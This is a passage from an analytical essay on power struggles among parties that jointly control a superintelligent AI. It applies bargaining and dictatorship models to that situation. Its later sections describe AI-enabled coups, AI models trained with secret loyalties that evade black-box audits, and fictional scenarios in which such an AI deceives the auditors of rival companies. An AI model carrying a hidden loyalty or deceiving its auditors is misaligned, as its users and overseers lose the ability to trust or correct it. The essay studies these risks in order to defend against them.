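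Skaperdas finds the motive in several wars that continued long after both sides knew each other's strength. He accepts that confusion helped to start the First World War, but asks why it went on once everyone could see the stalemate in the trenches. He also asks why the United States did not take the advantageous peace Japan was seeking near the end of the Second World War. He argues that the combatants were looking ahead, and that the Allies wanted to stop their enemies from ever recovering as Germany had after 1918 and were already competing with one another over the post-war order. Civil wars since the Second World War have lasted more than seven years on average, long enough for the parties to learn how much they lose by fighting.

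The cases are suggestive, and Skaperdas claims only that this motive worked alongside others. Wars could also continue because of hatred, or because leaders expected to lose office if they made peace. He treats each side as a single actor, without internal politics, and he knew of no systematic study that compared the rival explanations for particular wars. In his non-military example, litigants sometimes go to court instead of settling because a judgment gives the winner a firmer hold on the disputed property for years to come. This example may be the closest to a dispute among directors.

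### Authority and what it produces

The partners in these models can divide the prize into shares of any size. This is realistic for much of what a superintelligence would produce. Co-controllers could split revenue and computing time in almost any proportion, and they could all use the same research results.

Final authority is harder to split. If one partner orders the system to build a weapon and the other forbids it, at most one of them gets what it wants. They could each take charge of different subjects, but someone would have to decide whether a disputed case counts as defence or research, and that person would have the final say. They could also require both partners' consent to every order, but then they would share the authority without dividing it, and neither could use it when they disagreed.

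Making a second copy of the system would give each partner full authority over one copy, but it would also make them rivals, and each might have only half the hardware. Skaperdas describes indivisibility as the extreme case of increasing returns, where the whole is worth more than the sum of its parts. He suggests that whole plains and valleys often did better under one state because a single government could build better irrigation and transport.

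Large AI systems might work in a similar way. Suppose the system is worth 1 when it runs on all the available computers, and each of two half-sized systems is worth 0.35. If each partner has an even chance of winning the whole system in a fight, and loses 0.1 by fighting, then a fight is worth 0.4 to each. Both would rather fight than divide the hardware, but each would get 0.5 if they kept the system whole and split its output equally.

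Partners who want only what the system produces therefore have little reason to fight because control cannot be divided. The problem is greatest for partners who want to decide what the system does, and the number who want this depends on the partners' values.

### Lotteries, turns and payments

If only one partner can have the final say, the two can still look for a peaceful way to choose which one.

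**A lottery** can copy the odds of a fight without the damage. In the same example with odds of 0.6, both parties prefer a draw to a fight if it gives A sole authority with any probability between 0.5 and 0.7. Even cautious partners, who would rather have a certain share of something divisible, have reason to prefer the lottery to a fight, because a fight is also a gamble and does damage as well.

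If B loses the draw, it gets nothing by keeping its word but can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from a fight. B will keep its word only if its chance of winning a fight has fallen to 0.1 or less, so the draw must come with a large transfer of power to the winner. The same is true if A loses. The partners could give all their keys to a trustee, who would pass them to the winner, but the trustee would have sole control until then. They could also instruct the AI to hold the draw and obey the winner, but this works only if neither partner can change the instructions after seeing the result.

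**Taking turns** avoids deciding control by a single all-or-nothing draw, but it works only if the partner in charge hands over the system when its term ends. Suppose each term lasts one period, the discount factor is δ = 0.9, and full authority is worth 1 per period, or 10 if held forever. A partner who hands over on time waits one period and then holds every second term, which is worth about 4.7. If it refuses, it enters a fight that lowers its payoff by 1 and gives it permanent control with probability q, so it expects 10q − 1. It therefore hands over only if q is at most about 0.57.

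That leaves little room for any advantage from being in charge. If a term in command of a superintelligence raised q to 0.9, refusing would be worth 8. Shorter terms give the holder less time to strengthen its position, but even with very short terms, rotation would fail in this example if q exceeded 0.6. The partners can safely rotate a post that carries few powers, but that doesn't help them share final authority over the system.

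**Side payments** let one partner take sole authority and compensate the other. Buying what might otherwise cause a war has precedents. Fearon, quoted by Skaperdas, notes that princes once bought, sold and partitioned land. The United States purchased Louisiana and Alaska, and President McKinley explored buying Cuba in 1898 to avoid a war over it.

Skaperdas concludes that indivisibility can cause a war only if there is no money or substitute for it, the buyer cannot raise enough, or the other side will not sell. He suggests that rival ethnic claims to the same territory may involve such a refusal to sell, but notes that members of the same group often disagree about what compensation they would accept. Similarly, among parties who share control of a superintelligence, investors in an AI company might accept a large payment for their votes, while a government might refuse any price for its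 say over a system that could disarm it.

The buyer could also have serious trouble raising enough money. In the example with odds of 0.6, A would have to pay B between 0.3 and 0.5 of the future prize. With δ = 0.9, that is three to five times everything the system produces in one period, and A would have to pay it before gaining sole control. If A pays in instalments, it can stop as soon as B has given up its keys. France and Russia sold distant land and kept their armies, so they could defend what the buyer had paid them. A co-controller who sold its share of a superintelligence might be unable to defend anything against the buyer.

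All three remedies would leave both partners better off than fighting, but all three fail when a partner has to keep a promise it would rather break. This supports Powell's claim that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. His logic is right, but it can make the practical difficulty seem smaller than it is. Two partners who divide ten data centres each keep some strength to defend their share. If they instead give undivided authority to one partner, the other must give up nearly all its strength to make the transfer secure, and it then depends entirely on the winner's promises.

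## Hidden strength and mistaken suspicion

In the examples so far, the partners know each other's strength and fight because they cannot rely on promises. They can also fight because one misjudges what the other will accept. A bargaining range still exists, but the partner making the offer does not know where it lies.

The simplest case is shared optimism. If A and B both feel sure of winning, and each would lose 0.1 of the prize by fighting, each wants at least 0.9 and no division can satisfy both. Fearon asks how rational parties could both be so confident. National pride might cloud their judgement, or their analysts might read complicated evidence differently, but neither fits a strict definition of rationality. Fully rational parties disagree about the odds only if they have different information. Even then, each should realise that its own estimate leaves out what the other knows, and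 both would gain by pooling information and settling. Ignorance alone therefore cannot explain a fight. Fearon argues that the parties also fail to tell each other the truth because each has a reason to misrepresent its position.

### An offer that only a weak partner accepts

Suppose A proposes a division and B either accepts it or fights. B may have a hidden copy of the system. B would win a fight with probability 0.6 if it has the copy (a strong B) and 0.3 if it doesn't (a weak B). Fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, so a weak B accepts any share of at least 0.2, while a strong B accepts only 0.5 or more.

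A can play safe by offering 0.5, which B accepts in either case. If A offers only 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when B is weak. When B is strong, B fights, and A can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B is strong, the low offer is worth

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6,

which is more than the 0.5 that A gets by playing safe. A therefore makes the low offer, although it carries a 40 per cent risk of a fight that would waste a fifth of the prize.

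A faces the risk-return trade-off because demanding more gives it a better deal if B accepts but makes B more likely to refuse. In the example, the low offer gains A 0.3 if B is weak and loses it 0.2 if B is strong, so A makes the low offer whenever it thinks the chance that B is strong is below 60 per cent. The loss of 0.2 is the total value that fighting would destroy for the two sides. If fighting destroyed only 0.01 for each side, A would make the low offer until it was about 94 per cent sure that B was strong. If a superintelligence made seizure possible with little destruction, its owners would be much more willing to bet on each other's weakness.

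A strong B would like to announce its strength and get 0.5, but a weak B would gain 0.3 by making the same announcement, so A has no reason to believe it. B could prove its claim by showing A the copy, but A might then find a way to disable the copy, and B would lose its strength.

Fearon adds that the problem remains even if both sides agree on the odds of winning, because A may not know how much B minds fighting. In his model, A takes something and B decides whether to accept it or fight. Under broad conditions, if fighting would not do A too much harm, A does best by taking enough to create some risk of war. A co-controller could take a similar risk by giving itself a new access right and waiting to see whether anyone objects.

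### What co-controllers could hide

Much of what would matter in a struggle over an AI system is harder to detect than an army, whose tanks can be counted in satellite images. A partner could run an extra copy of the system on computers the others do not know about. A partner's testing team might discover that a new version can break into the other partners' networks, but leave this out of its report.

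A partner could also give the system private instructions, for example to report what the others ask it. In the extreme case, someone could train it to have a secret loyalty. Partners can make side deals without any equipment. If two of five partners have promised to back each other, the five formal votes no longer show the real balance of power.

An honest partner cannot easily prove that it is hiding nothing. Even if it opens every data centre it owns to inspection, the others may still suspect that it has rented computers under another name. A partner may also hide weakness. If its best engineers have just resigned, it would not want the others to find out before the next negotiation.

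### How a leader outgrows his allies

Dictators and their inner circles have long faced similar uncertainty. Few dictators control enough resources to govern alone, so they share power with generals, party officials or other members of the elite. *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik, 2009) models a dictator who can use his position to gain power at his allies' expense. No independent authority can enforce their power-sharing agreement, so the allies can deter him only by threatening a revolt, which in practice usually means a coup.

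A revolt may fail, however. As Svolik explains in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, even slight uncertainty about its success limits the allies' ability to deter the leader. Suppose an ally's position is worth 20, and a revolt would restore it in full if it succeeded but cost the ally everything if it failed. If the revolt has an 80 per cent chance of success, it is worth 16 to the ally, who will tolerate any loss that leaves it with at least that much. The loss makes the leader stronger. If a revolt's chance of success then falls to 60 per cent, the ally will tolerate being left with 12, and if it falls to 20 per cent, with 4.

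This sketch is simpler than Svolik's model, and allies who saw where the process was heading would revolt sooner. If a leader needed five successful power grabs to become invincible, and each carried a 30 per cent chance of his overthrow, only about one leader in six would succeed. Svolik likewise concludes that personal autocracy should be rare but should keep appearing in all kinds of dictatorship.

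Svolik distinguishes contested autocracies from established ones. In a contested autocracy, the allies can still use the threat of revolt to restrain the leader, though imperfectly. In an established autocracy, the leader is so powerful that they can no longer credibly threaten him. Svolik finds the same contrast in Machiavelli, who wrote that the King of France could not take away his barons' privileges without endangering himself, whereas the Turkish sultan's ministers were his slaves. Established autocrats usually lose office for reasons unrelated to their allies. A foreign invasion removed Saddam Hussein, a popular uprising removed Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke.

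Among co-controllers, the partner who runs the system day to day is in the leader's position. That partner might add an administrator, claim an emergency exemption from the approval rules, or deliver the logs a week late. None of these steps alone would seem to justify shutting down a valuable system. But each could make a later shutdown harder, until the other partners could no longer stop the system.

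### Councils that make encroachment visible

Allies also need to know when a leader is cheating. Boix and Svolik (2013) argue in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government* that parties, legislatures and advisory councils help dictatorships survive because they reduce the secrecy between a ruler and his allies. Regular meetings and fixed rules let the allies exchange information and make it obvious when the ruler ignores them.

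The formal model appears in a 2009 working paper of the same title. Boix and Svolik assume that joint rule produces benefits in good periods and nothing in bad ones, and that only the ruler sees which it is. An ally who receives nothing cannot tell whether the ruler is stealing or there was nothing to share. If the allies never revolt, the ruler can steal whenever he likes, but if they revolt every time they receive nothing, they will sometimes overthrow an honest ruler in a bad period.

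Let a be the allies' combined share of the benefits in a good period, b the chance that a period is good, and r the chance that a revolt succeeds. As before, a gain that comes one period later is worth δ times as much. Without a council, the ruler keeps his promise only if

δ ≥ a/[a + r(b − a)].

If a council shows everyone the accounts, the condition becomes

δ ≥ a/[a + rb(1 − a)].

The second threshold is always lower. With a council, an honest ruler no longer risks his position in every bad period, so he has more to lose by cheating.

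With a = 0.5, b = 0.7 and r = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.83 without a council and 0.74 with one. A ruler with δ = 0.85 keeps his promise either way, but without a council he has a 15 per cent chance in each period of losing power through no fault of his own. If he becomes stronger and r falls to 0.3, the thresholds rise to 0.89 and 0.83, and he shares power only if there is a council. At r = 0.2 the thresholds are 0.93 and 0.88, and he cheats even with a council, so transparency helps only while the allies can still act on what they see.

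Boix and Svolik support this with the history of the Soviet Politburo. Until Stalin's purges of 1936–38, its members generally followed formal rules on membership, agendas and decisions. The written rules hardly changed afterwards, but Stalin chose who attended and where, the members often met late at night, and nobody kept records. When his health declined in the early 1950s and he spent more time away from Moscow, the remaining leaders held about 40 formal meetings a year, with set agendas and responsibilities. Collective leadership returned after his death, and it let members notice Khrushchev's growing independence early enough for several of them to try to remove him in 1957, though they failed.

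Boix and Svolik's statistical evidence covers dictatorships since 1950 and focuses on legislatures, which a dictator may find harder to manipulate than weaker institutions. Leaders with a legislature stayed in office for 8.5 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for those without. With wealth, regime type and other factors held constant, leaders with a legislature faced about one-eighth the risk of a coup. Legislatures were also less likely to appear where one product dominated exports, which Boix and Svolik take as a sign that the ruler needs fewer allies. A dictator's yearly chance of creating one was about 1 in 8 in a highly diversified economy and 1 in 28 in a single-product economy. Oil exports, however, had no clear effect.

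The coup figure is an association, which could arise because rulers who already feel safe are more willing to keep a legislature. Boix and Svolik caution that such data only roughly capture whether rulers follow the formal rules. Yan writes in *A Bomb from Insiders or Outsiders?* that most empirical work on how these institutions relate to the length of dictators' rule has given inconsistent results. The Politburo is better evidence for the narrower claim that a council loses its value once its leader can rule without the other members.

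A council of co-controllers could meet on fixed dates, give every member the same logs, and allow changes to access only by a recorded decision. Any unrecorded change would then be a visible breach, so members would not have to guess what it meant. But if one partner could run the system alone from its own data centres, it would have the kind of dominance Stalin had after the purges, and the others could do little to stop it.

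### How one mistake can start a lasting conflict

Suspicion can also persist when nobody is trying to seize control. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) separates three kinds of imperfect information. Mistrust is uncertainty about an opponent's preferences or capabilities. Misperception is a mistaken or incomplete view of what the opponent has done. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the opponent has seen or how much it trusts you.

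In their basic model, two partners each choose between restraint and aggression. Both get 1 if both show restraint and 0 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, it gets g, which is less than 1, and its victim loses l. A normal partner therefore prefers mutual restraint, while a bad partner is always aggressive. If a normal partner thinks the other is bad with probability m and otherwise expects restraint, its own restraint is worth (1 − m) − ml and aggression is worth (1 − m)g. Restraint is at least as good if

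m ≤ (1 − g)/(1 − g + l).

With g = 0.5 and l = 1, the limit is one third, and each partner's estimate of the chance that the other is bad has to be below it. If everyone knows that A is normal but A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B is bad, A will be aggressive, and a normal B who foresees this will be aggressive too.

Peace can be easier when the partners act in turn. If B can see what A does before responding, A gains nothing from surprise. With the same payoffs and a 5 per cent chance that B mistakes restraint for aggression, A is willing to begin with restraint if it puts the chance that B is bad below about 47 per cent. This assumes that the victim of aggression can still hit back, but a partner who has lost all access to the system could not.

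Suppose the partners now meet repeatedly and take turns going first. Both are normal, but each starts by thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the other is bad. A shows restraint in the first round, but B mistakes this for aggression. Because normal partners rarely look aggressive, B's estimate that A is bad rises to 69 per cent, and B responds with aggression. In the next round B goes first and is aggressive again. A knows that B may be reacting to a misreading, but still puts the chance that B is bad at 53 per cent, and becomes aggressive as well. B's single mistake leads to permanent aggression, because neither partner shows restraint again and so neither can learn that the other is normal.

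The outcome is different if both partners can see that B made a mistake. A then understands why B is aggressive and keeps showing restraint until B perceives that restraint correctly. Bad partners never show restraint, so B knows that A is normal, and the two settle into peace. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that, in their model, when all misperceptions are public, normal partners eventually reach peace if their initial mistrust is low enough.

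If the partners remember only the latest action, as when new officials inherit a quarrel, conflicts end and start again. Someone who joins a long quarrel knows it may have begun with an accident, so in the example the partners return to restraint every third round, whatever they saw last. If the chance of a misreading falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, they return to restraint only every twelfth round. Apparent aggression is stronger evidence of bad intentions when mistakes are rare, so conflicts begin less often but last longer. The share of time spent in conflict stays above some minimum even as mistakes become extremely rare.

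Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare these cycles to the civil wars between Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives, which recurred from 1851 until a power-sharing agreement in 1957. In 1948 the Conservatives saw riots in Bogotá as a Liberal move against them, and their reaction led to a much larger war. Hard-line leaders negotiated the 1957 agreement, which suggests that peace did not depend on the two sides becoming more moderate.

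The repeated model assumes that the partners care only about the current round. Patient partners might risk restraint to find out whom they are dealing with. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite work by Andrew Kydd in which this can produce peace even when mistrust is too high for peace in a single meeting. The model's prediction of a permanent trap is therefore probably too pessimistic for partners who expect to work together for years. A council can still use the distinction between public and private mistakes. If B sees a log entry that looks like an unauthorised copy of the weights, it should raise the matter openly before reacting. The entry may record a routine backup, and A cannot explain it without knowing that B is worried.

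### Would a common AI adviser help?

The partners might go further and have an AI adviser they all trust do the checking. It could read every partner's logs and report only what they had agreed to disclose, such as whether anyone was running an unregistered copy. A strong partner could then prove its strength without showing the others how to counter it. The adviser could also give everyone the same estimate of how a fight would end, which would reduce disagreements caused by pride or by the difficulty of the analysis. In the earlier example, A would learn whether B was weak or strong and could make an offer that B would accept.

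Much depends on whether the adviser can inspect things for itself or has to rely on what the partners tell it. Suppose each partner has an even chance of holding some hidden advantage. A partner with the advantage beats one without it 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise the odds are even. Fighting costs each side 0.1. A partner with the advantage can then expect

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.6

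from a fight, and will not accept less. If the adviser's proposals always led to peace, partners without the advantage would also have to get 0.6 on average, because otherwise they would claim to have it. Two partners cannot each get 0.6 of a prize worth 1. However clever the adviser, some risk of fighting remains.

Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, prove a general version of this result. When the parties are uncertain about relative strength and the costs of war are low enough, no bargaining procedure based on voluntary agreements, including mediation, can rule out war. An outsider could remove the risk by paying the parties to settle, which in this example would require an additional 0.2 of the prize's value. Uncertainty about costs is less dangerous. If both partners know that the odds are even and that fighting has some cost for each of them, both will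 always prefer an equal split to fighting, and they do not need an adviser to find it.

An adviser with the right to inspect the partners' computers could do better, because it would not have to take their word. But it could inspect only the computers it knew about, and a partner with a hidden copy would have a strong reason not to disclose it. So even if the adviser found nothing, it could not rule out a hidden copy.

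The adviser may also favor one partner. Someone has to train it, run it and decide whose instructions it follows. If it is the shared system itself, a partner with privileged access could order it to withhold certain findings. Even an impartial adviser would be of limited use if the partners doubted it, and a partner would have most reason to doubt an adviser that called its position weak and told it to accept less. Assuming that the AI obeys whoever validly commands it does not help, since the partners may disagree about who may command the adviser.

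Better information also doesn't make promises binding. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay on states racing to build superintelligence, argues that commitment problems add more to the risk of war than private information does. Accurate advice could even cause a fight. In the earlier example of preventive war, B would wait if it believed that A's chance of winning would stay at about 0.5, but would attack if an adviser correctly reported that the chance was about to rise to 0.6.

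## How one faction could seize sole control

Whether a partner responds to such a warning by trying to seize sole control depends on what it already has, what it could win, and what it would have left if it failed. Let S be the value that a party places on its present share, W the value of sole control, and L the value of what it keeps after a failed attempt. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, it is worth pW + (1 − p)L on average. The party gains by trying if this is more than S, which means

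p > (S − L)/(W − L).

Suppose a party values sole control at 1 and a failed attempt at 0. If it holds a third of the resources and values resources in proportion to their amount, it will attempt a seizure whenever its chance of success is above one third. If that third instead gives it 95 per cent of what it wants, it will attempt a seizure only when its chance of success is above 95 per cent.

The threshold also depends on what happens to a plotter that fails. If the others need its data centres and let it keep a fifth of the prize, the threshold for the proportional party falls from one third to one sixth. If failure means prison, and the party considers that as bad as losing another half of the prize (L = −0.5), the threshold rises to 56 per cent. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on tampering with AI systems, lists criminal prosecution for an insider who is caught, but only diplomatic damage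 and possible sanctions for a state. A state in a consortium might therefore accept a lower chance of success than an executive in a company would.

### What the partners want

The difference between one third and 95 per cent comes entirely from the parties' values. For a party with proportional values, the last unit of resources is worth as much as the first, while a party with satiable values gets most of what it wants from a small share.

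A common way to model satiable values is to assume that each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same amount. If the whole prize is a billion times what a failed plotter would keep, it is worth nine of these increases. A third of the prize is worth about 8.5, or 95 per cent as much as the whole, and a tenth is worth 89 per cent as much. A party with satiable values and a tenth of the prize would therefore attempt a seizure only if its chance of success were above 89 per cent, while a party that values resources in proportion to their amount would attempt one at any chance above 10 per cent.

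We can only guess what co-controllers would value. A modest share of what a superintelligence produces would satisfy the wish for comfort, health and a secure family many times over. Ambitions for the world are often satisfied only in proportion to the resources available. Someone who hopes to settle other planets with people of their own faith gains from every additional planet. So does an altruist who believes they would do more good with resources than anyone else would, so good intentions don't guarantee restraint. A state that wants to be stronger than its neighbour, however, gains nothing if both become a thousand times richer.

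Most people have both satiable wants, which a limited share of the prize can largely meet, and proportional wants, for which twice the share is worth twice as much. If satiable wants make up 90 per cent of what a party cares about, a third of the prize is worth about 89 per cent as much to it as the whole. Others can safely share control with such a party as long as seizing sole control is risky, but not if the system can make success nearly certain.

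Scruples can also deter a party from seizing sole control. A party that would enjoy sole control less after betraying its partners might value it at only 0.9. If it values its present share at 0.95, it would not attempt a seizure even if success were certain. But people who reach the top of a large company or a government have usually competed hard for power, so it would be unwise to assume that every member of a ruling group has such scruples.

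### When a satisfied partner acts out of fear

A satisfied party has a lot to lose if its partner seizes control. Suppose it values its share at 0.95 and believes its partner will attempt a seizure with probability r. Either side's attempt would succeed with probability p if it moved first. If the partner's attempt succeeds, the party has nothing, and if it fails, the party keeps its share. Waiting is then worth 0.95(1 − pr), and attempting a seizure at once is worth p.

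With p = 0.6, the party waits unless it thinks the probability that the other will attempt a seizure is above 61 per cent. This threshold falls to 20 per cent with p = 0.8 and to 6 per cent with p = 0.9. Two partners who are content with what they have could therefore plot against each other once seizure becomes easy, because each fears that the other will act first.

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, imagines a struggle for control in which each side can describe its own move as defensive. Executives who think about taking over tell themselves that the President may soon order the AI systems to be loyal to him personally, so they must act first. The President might think that no unelected chief executive should hold so much power, and plan an executive order as a first step.

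### Three ways AI could raise the odds

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three factors that could raise a plotter's chance of success: AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leaders, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities. The report is mainly about coups against a state and assumes AI systems far more capable than those of 2025. Co-controllers of a superintelligence would start with much more access to the AI than most people who plot against a state.

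Machines with **open loyalty to a leader** could free that leader from the people on whom even dictators depend. Forethought considers people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders a crucial historical check on power. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If machines that obey one person replaced the soldiers, that person would not have to win soldiers over. The machines would not have to replace the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

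Suppose a plot succeeds unless a participant refuses or reports it, and each participant has a 90 per cent chance of going along. A plot with ten human participants then succeeds 35 per cent of the time, and one with two succeeds 81 per cent. For a party that holds a third of the prize and values shares in proportion to their size, replacing eight of the ten people with obedient machines would turn a marginal gamble into an attractive one. Real people influence one another, so their refusals would not be independent, but a plot that needs fewer people still has fewer ways to fail.

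An AI that obeys whoever validly commands it offers little protection against a seizure of control, because a leader's orders may well be valid. Forethought imagines an AI engineer that follows any legal instruction, and so would carry out an unethical order that no law forbids. It also imagines robot soldiers that must obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. Every member of a ruling group has real authority over something, so a faction might be able to seize control just by interpreting its own powers broadly while the others are slow to object.

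Automation could also make the check stronger. Copies of the same system tend to respond alike, so if one refused to help a plotter, the others might refuse too. An appendix to *AI 2027* suggests that developers could test military AI thoroughly for willingness to help with a coup, and train it to follow its best interpretation of the law or to stay out of a constitutional crisis. The co-controllers would have to agree to do this before any of them could impose a different choice.

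*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says a model has a **secret loyalty** when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests (its "principal") without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to create secret loyalties, especially once AI systems do most of the research and few humans see how the next model is built. A secretly loyal system could also pass its loyalty on to the systems it helps build.

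The members of a ruling group would be unusually exposed to a hidden loyalty in the system. They would all rely on it for advice, security and perhaps counting their votes, so a single hidden loyalty could compromise all of them at once. The system could fully help whoever it was secretly loyal to and give the others slightly worse advice, and they would have no second system of similar ability to compare it with.

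**Exclusive access** means that a few people can use capabilities that others lack, such as weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion or hacking. Forethought expects rising costs, faster AI progress and government takeovers to leave fewer frontier projects, and expects fewer people within each project to have full use of the newest system. A chief executive could demand unmonitored access on grounds of productivity, or a head of state on grounds of national security, and either might then hide how capable the system had become.

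A co-controller may mistake an equal vote for equal strength, whereas an outsider knows it is weaker than the project. Exclusive access also worsens the other two factors, since the best system could help its user get loyal AI into the army or hide a loyalty that weaker tools cannot find.

### Creating and detecting a hidden loyalty

Researchers have already built a simple version of a secretly loyal model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained versions of an open-weight language model with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. The models acted as ordinary assistants unless a user showed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, in which case they encouraged the user to act.

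Models of all three sizes showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of new test conversations in which the condition was present, with 200 such conversations per model. They showed it in at most one conversation in 40 without the condition and at most one in 100 with a different politician, and this selectivity makes such a model hard to catch.

Auditors who could see only the models' answers did badly. Lamerton and Roger tried five methods of questioning and collected 30 answers per method from each model. No answer exposed the loyalty when the auditor knew only that the model might have one, or when the auditor knew what would activate it. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the success rate rose to at most 17 per cent.

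That figure amounts to five of 30 answers. The untrained models gave no such answers, so an auditor who had the right name and recognised the behaviour would have had good reason for alarm. However, the researchers judged the answers against a definition of the loyalty that a real auditor would not have. They also trained three further models on data in which the harmful examples were rarer, and no method exposed the loyalty in more than one in 30 of these models' answers.

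An automated auditing agent did no better. It ran 20 audits for each model and level of knowledge, and could not reliably tell the trained models from ordinary ones unless it knew both the politician and the condition. Even then, the smallest ordinary model gave answers that looked loyal in 70 per cent of its audits, compared with 40 per cent for its trained counterpart.

Co-controllers who feared that the system was secretly loyal to one of them would have a short list of suspects. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a LessWrong essay, estimates that about 25 possible principals (those an AI might secretly serve) deserve high priority, or between 500 and 2,000 if auditors include every insider with access to training. A ruling committee might have 20 members or fewer, so it could test the system for loyalty to each of them, but it would still have to guess which conditions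 trigger that loyalty. Testing for loyalty to 20 members under 50 possible conditions, with 20 audits for each pair, would take 20,000 audits, and these would miss a loyalty to a deputy or an outside ally.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 random transcripts from each of several datasets. When an eighth of the data was harmful, five of the seven transcripts with the highest concern rating were harmful. When only one in 32 transcripts was harmful, one of the three with the highest rating was. They argue that finding one harmful transcript is enough to start an investigation. But a sample of 100 would contain about 12 harmful transcripts in the first case and three in the second, so the monitor gave its highest rating to fewer than half of them. The counts are also very small, and they warn that more sophisticated attackers might disguise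 their data. The method also works only for a co-controller who can see all the data, which the partner in charge of training might not allow.

These experiments did not test methods that examine a model's internal workings, which Lamerton and Roger think may be more effective. The experiments also do not show that anyone could give a system a broad loyalty, which would let it judge for itself when and how to help its principal. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats whether this is possible as an open question. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* suggests that hidden loyalties could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research, because a system with a hidden loyalty could then interfere with its successors.

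A deployed product has shown a mild form of the behaviour. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recounts that in July 2025, Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Its developer xAI, which Musk founded, called this unintended. The case shows that a widely used system can defer to one person without its users being told, though it isn't evidence of a plan to seize control.

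### Two scenarios of a committee in charge

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the President merges the trailing American companies into a fictional firm called OpenBrain. An Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President, then takes charge of the leading American AI project. The AI Futures Project says it does not recommend the course the story describes.

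The committee's rules address all three of Forethought's risk factors. Only the full committee can approve changes to the document that governs the AI's behaviour, and the committee's formal orders take priority over any single leader's. Under this document, the AI must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future systems. All members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of every interaction with the most powerful models, so nobody can secretly ask them for help against a colleague.

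Some members consider seizing control before these rules are in place, but none goes through with it. Some have scruples, and others worry that their allies would lose their nerve and betray them, or that the AI would betray them. They also do not want to deceive the safety researchers on whom their lives may depend. The systems at this stage reason in readable English, which makes a secret loyalty much easier to detect. Most of these obstacles lower the chance of success, which can change as the technology does.

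The AI Futures Project does not expect the committee to last. Once the public understood how much power the committee held, it would demand that power back. The committee would then have to give it up or use the AI to undermine democracy, perhaps after purging some of its own members. Members who favour democracy could warn Congress or the press, and a split committee could not turn the AI against everyone else. Other members might fear that superintelligent investigators would uncover their past crimes if they lost their position. The AI could also find strategies that are extremely unlikely to fail. With a 98 per cent chance of success, even a party that already gets 95 per cent of what it wants would gain by trying.

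In a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, OpenBrain's chief executive fears that the government will push him aside, so he makes the company's AI secretly loyal to himself. When the government later sets up an oversight committee, he loses his special access and has to accept its votes. The other members believe they now share power, but the AI is still loyal to him. Rival executives become suspicious and have their own AI systems audit OpenBrain's, which is by then capable enough to deceive them. The committee attributes the executives' remaining doubts to envy.

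Shared logs and voting rules would not have helped this second committee, because the decisive act came before its first meeting. A group that takes over an existing system inherits whatever its builders put into it. The new partners would need to examine how the system was made, or have it retrained under joint supervision, to be confident in their shares of control.

The story depends on the strong assumptions that developers can give an AI the goals they want but cannot reliably check which goals it has, that one company is far ahead of the rest, and that its chief executive is hungry for power. The AI Futures Project admits that the assumptions about goals are in some tension, since it is hard to instil a goal without being able to tell whether it is there. Its team members' guesses at the probability that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, if AI systems do not take over themselves,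 range from 2 to 20 per cent.

### What could stop a plot

A plot usually needs collaborators, any of whom could inform on it. AI reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the plotter may still need someone to grant access, ignore an alert or explain a missing log. Collaborators also have reason to hesitate. Forethought points out that a successful plotter could later replace even his closest allies with AI. A collaborator who expects this has little to gain from the plot. He would want very good odds of success before helping, and without them would do better to inform the other partners.

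A lone plotter still has to tell the AI what to do. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that defenders could therefore focus on the messages people send to the AIs that replace human AI researchers, since these are easier to understand than a superhuman machine's work. Among co-controllers, this works only if nobody has a private channel to the AI. In the second scenario, the chief executive's assistant keeps no logs, so there is no record of the message that would have exposed him.

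The partners could also use rival AI systems to check the shared one. A hidden loyalty in one company's model is unlikely to appear in another's, since the same person would have had to compromise both. If three independent systems work on the same problem and one favours its principal, the other two may expose it. This argument is strong as long as the systems have similar abilities. But according to the same essay, one company will more likely than not pull far ahead, and a merger like the one in *AI 2027* would eliminate the independent systems.

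Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a proposal from the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries. The proposal would keep more rivals available to check each other's systems, but it would also preserve several separate projects, each of which might worry that another was about to gain a decisive lead.

Deterrence works best against people whom the other partners can remove. A researcher caught plotting to seize control can lose their job, access and freedom, so catching them once may end the threat. But a plotting head of state may have authority over the prosecutor, and expelling the company that runs the data centres could mean shutting down the system. The remaining partners might then prefer to forgive the attempt, and a partner who expected forgiveness would be willing to try with much less confidence of success.

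## How many co-controllers can hold together

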